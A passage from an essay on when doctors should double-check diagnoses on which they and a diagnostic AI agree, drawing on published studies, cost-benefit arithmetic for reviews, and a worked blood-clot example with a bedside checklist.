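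The dermatologists alone were right on about 65% of the images, but when the network agreed with them, the shared answer was right about 88% of the time. Someone who knew this should have become more confident after agreement and kept the shared answer in most cases. But the dermatologists also became more confident when both were wrong, even though the screen showed the network's low confidence. Seeing it may have limited the increase, since their confidence rose by 7.5 points when both were wrong and by 12.4 when both were right.

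The melanoma classifier that Wies and colleagues discuss is also an older system, though it explained its diagnoses. Before seeing any advice, clinicians shared 150 errors and 853 correct answers with it. After seeing its diagnoses and explanations, they corrected 19 of the shared errors but abandoned 58 of the shared correct answers, so three-quarters of their changes to agreed answers were for the worse.

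Some of this was probably inconsistency, because the sessions were at least two weeks apart and people don't always judge the same picture the same way twice. Even so, telling doctors to think again may not help much. There were 5.7 times as many correct agreements as wrong ones, so changes of mind would have reduced errors overall only if they were more than 5.7 times as likely after a wrong agreement as after a correct one, and they were only about 1.9 times as likely.

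Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend pop-up messages reminding doctors that an AI's confirmation could be wrong. They find it implausible that the reminders would do harm, but nobody seems to have tested this, and the melanoma counts give some reason to doubt it. A reminder could be useful if it prompts a doctor to look at new evidence, but if it only makes her less sure, she may give up a correct diagnosis.

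Recent studies of explanations leave the question mostly open. In the lung cancer study by Prelaj and colleagues, the tool showed doctors how much each fact about the patient had contributed to its forecast. It misled non-specialists less often than specialists, but even the non-specialists followed 63.6% of its wrong suggestions. We can't tell from that percentage how many of them had made the same mistake before they saw the forecast.

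In the skin study led by Orson Xu, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI. The physicians' steady accuracy is good evidence that they resist being talked out of correct answers, but weak evidence that they notice when the AI agrees with their mistakes, because a physician who has already made the same mistake as the AI can keep it without becoming any less accurate.

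### When a check is worth its cost

A doctor should check an agreed answer when

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × harm prevented > cost of the check

The chance that a check finds the error depends on how much it differs from the judgements already made. A colleague who examines the same patient in the same way may make the same mistake, so she is probably less likely to find a shared error than her usual accuracy suggests. The relevant harm is only what finding the error in time would prevent. The downsides of checking include staff time, delay, side effects and the risk of overturning a correct answer.

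Suppose a colleague's review finds half of the errors among the agreed answers in Amoei and colleagues' example. Preventing one error would then take about 115 reviews on average. If each review takes ten minutes, that is about 19 hours of a doctor's time. Reviewing is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than that time, which is probably true for a missed cancer but not for a choice between two similar skin creams.

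The threshold is much lower for disagreements. The clinician is wrong in 80 of the 140, so if a review again finds half of her errors, the harm prevented by correcting an error has to be only about 3.5 times the burden of a review. Kempt and Nagel are therefore right that a hospital with few doctors to spare should start with disagreements, but it should also review agreements when a mistake would be very serious.

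Suppose the doctor and the AI both conclude that a patient has no clot, and their errors overlap as in the partly shared case, so she still has a 1.2% chance of having one. If a scan finds 95% of clots, 30% of untreated patients would die, and treatment would save all of them, the hospital would prevent about one death for every 300 scans. The true benefit is almost certainly smaller, because 30% is the highest figure Pozzi and colleagues give and the clots that both parties miss are probably small. Each scan also exposes a patient to radiation and dye. A phone call the next day to ask about her breathing would find fewer clots, but it costs so little that it could easily be the better check.

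The benefit also varies between patients. In the earlier example, a patient whom both the clinician and the AI had cleared had a 3.3% chance of a clot if they had long-standing heart disease and a 0.03% chance if they did not. On the same assumptions about scans and treatment, the hospital would need about 105 scans to prevent one death in the first group and roughly 10,000 in the second.

### Which agreements to check

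Suppose the hospital asks a colleague to review some of the 860 agreed cases without seeing either answer. She finds half of the errors in the cases she reviews and wrongly objects to one correct answer in ten. The hospital could have her check every case, a random tenth, or a tenth chosen because something about them is worrying. Suppose the worrying tenth includes 9 of the 15 errors.

| Agreed cases checked | Number of checks | Errors found, on average | Correct answers challenged |
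|---|---|---|---|
| All | 860 | 7.5 | 85 |
| Random tenth | 86 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Flagged tenth | 86 | 4.5 | 8 |

Checking everything finds the most errors, but it also produces 85 mistaken objections that somebody has to settle. Checking a random sample takes a tenth of the work and finds a tenth as many errors, so it is no more efficient than checking everything. Checking flagged cases finds one error for every 19 reviews, compared with one for every 115 under the other two methods. This advantage depends entirely on my assumption that 9 of the 15 errors are flagged. If only one or two were flagged, checking flagged cases would be about as efficient as checking a random sample.

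Amoei and colleagues recommend using warning signs to flag cases for review, rather than reviewing a fixed share of cases. The signs include a rare, atypical or urgent case, unsupported citations, and answers that change when the model runs again. They have not tested this approach, and say the natural next study is to compare it with uniform review.

Severity is the easiest reason to defend for checking further, because a check can prevent more harm even if the agreement is no more likely to be wrong than usual. An atypical presentation makes a shared error more likely, but it may also make a colleague less likely to find the error, so a different kind of test would probably be more useful than another opinion. Doubtful grounds suggest which check to make. If the doctor thought the chest X-ray was clear and the AI's output depended on a shadow in it, she should look at the X-ray again, which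 takes a minute.

Low confidence from the AI may also be a good sign that an agreement needs checking. In Maron and colleagues' study, the network's average confidence was 39 points lower when both were wrong than when both were right. The dermatologists' confidence before they saw its answers was only 6 points lower. If other systems behave the same way, checking only when the doctor feels uncertain would miss many false confirmations. Kempt and Nagel waive further discussion only when the AI agrees with a "sufficiently high confidence level". A hospital that applied this condition strictly would check many of the agreements that worry their critics.

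A study of tissue slides, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, supports the same conclusion. Eight pathologists reviewed 115 cases with an AI's help and missed a diagnosis 35 times, including 19 slides that both they and the AI got wrong. The errors came from six cases. The AI had low confidence in all six, which had features such as slide damage, a badly angled cut or a cancer hidden beneath a normal surface. In four of the six, pathologists had found the cancer when they worked without the AI, so they would not have made some of these mistakes on their own.

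Finding a pattern in past errors is easier than predicting new ones, though. A hospital also needs to know how many correct diagnoses have low confidence, because a flag that picks out half of all cases saves little work. It should test any proposed flag on past cases before relying on it.

Random checks are useful for this purpose even though they find few errors. In the example, the 774 unflagged cases still contain 6 errors. If the hospital reviewed a random 86 of these cases, there would be about an even chance that the sample included none of the errors, so the hospital would need to combine the results of many such samples. Without random checks, it would learn only about the cases it already considered risky, and could not discover, for example, that a software update had caused new errors in patients who looked straightforward.

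### A checklist for the bedside

A doctor can't do these calculations during a busy shift, but she can ask a few questions when the AI agrees with her:

1. Did I record my own answer before I saw the AI's?
2. What did the AI use that I hadn't already taken into account?
3. What could have misled both of us?
4. What will happen to the patient if we are both wrong?
5. What is the quickest check that could show it?

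Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the swollen calf wrote down "suspected embolism" before opening the AI's output. The woman needs a scan in every version of the case, because without one she might take blood thinners for months unnecessarily. But the scanner is busy for the next three hours. The woman had a bleeding ulcer last year, so suppose the doctor would start treatment before the scan only if the chance of a clot were above 60%.

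To answer the second question, the doctor needs the hospital's log of the AI's inputs and the results of the hospital's earlier tests on the system. The probabilities below start from 47%, the figure her own suspicion justified in the invented group. They assume that a positive result from the tracing has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, the same as the Mayo network's for severe clots.

| | Tracing version | Note version | Scanner version |
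|---|---|---|---|
| New information from the AI | Heart tracing and blood gases | None | None about a clot |
| What could mislead both | Long-standing lung disease | Anything that misled the doctor | Anything that misled the doctor, since the AI's output doesn't depend on the illness |
| Chance of a clot | 67% | 47% | 47% |
| Quick check | Look for an older tracing | Run the AI again without her opinion | Run the AI again with the mark cropped out |
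| Before the scan | Start blood thinners | Wait | Wait |

The quick check could change the decision. If an older tracing shows the same strain on the heart, lung disease becomes a more likely explanation for the AI's result, and the doctor should return her estimate to about 47% and wait for the scan. In the note version, the AI might still return "pulmonary embolism likely" from the findings alone, but she should still wait if that output is based on the same calf and operation.
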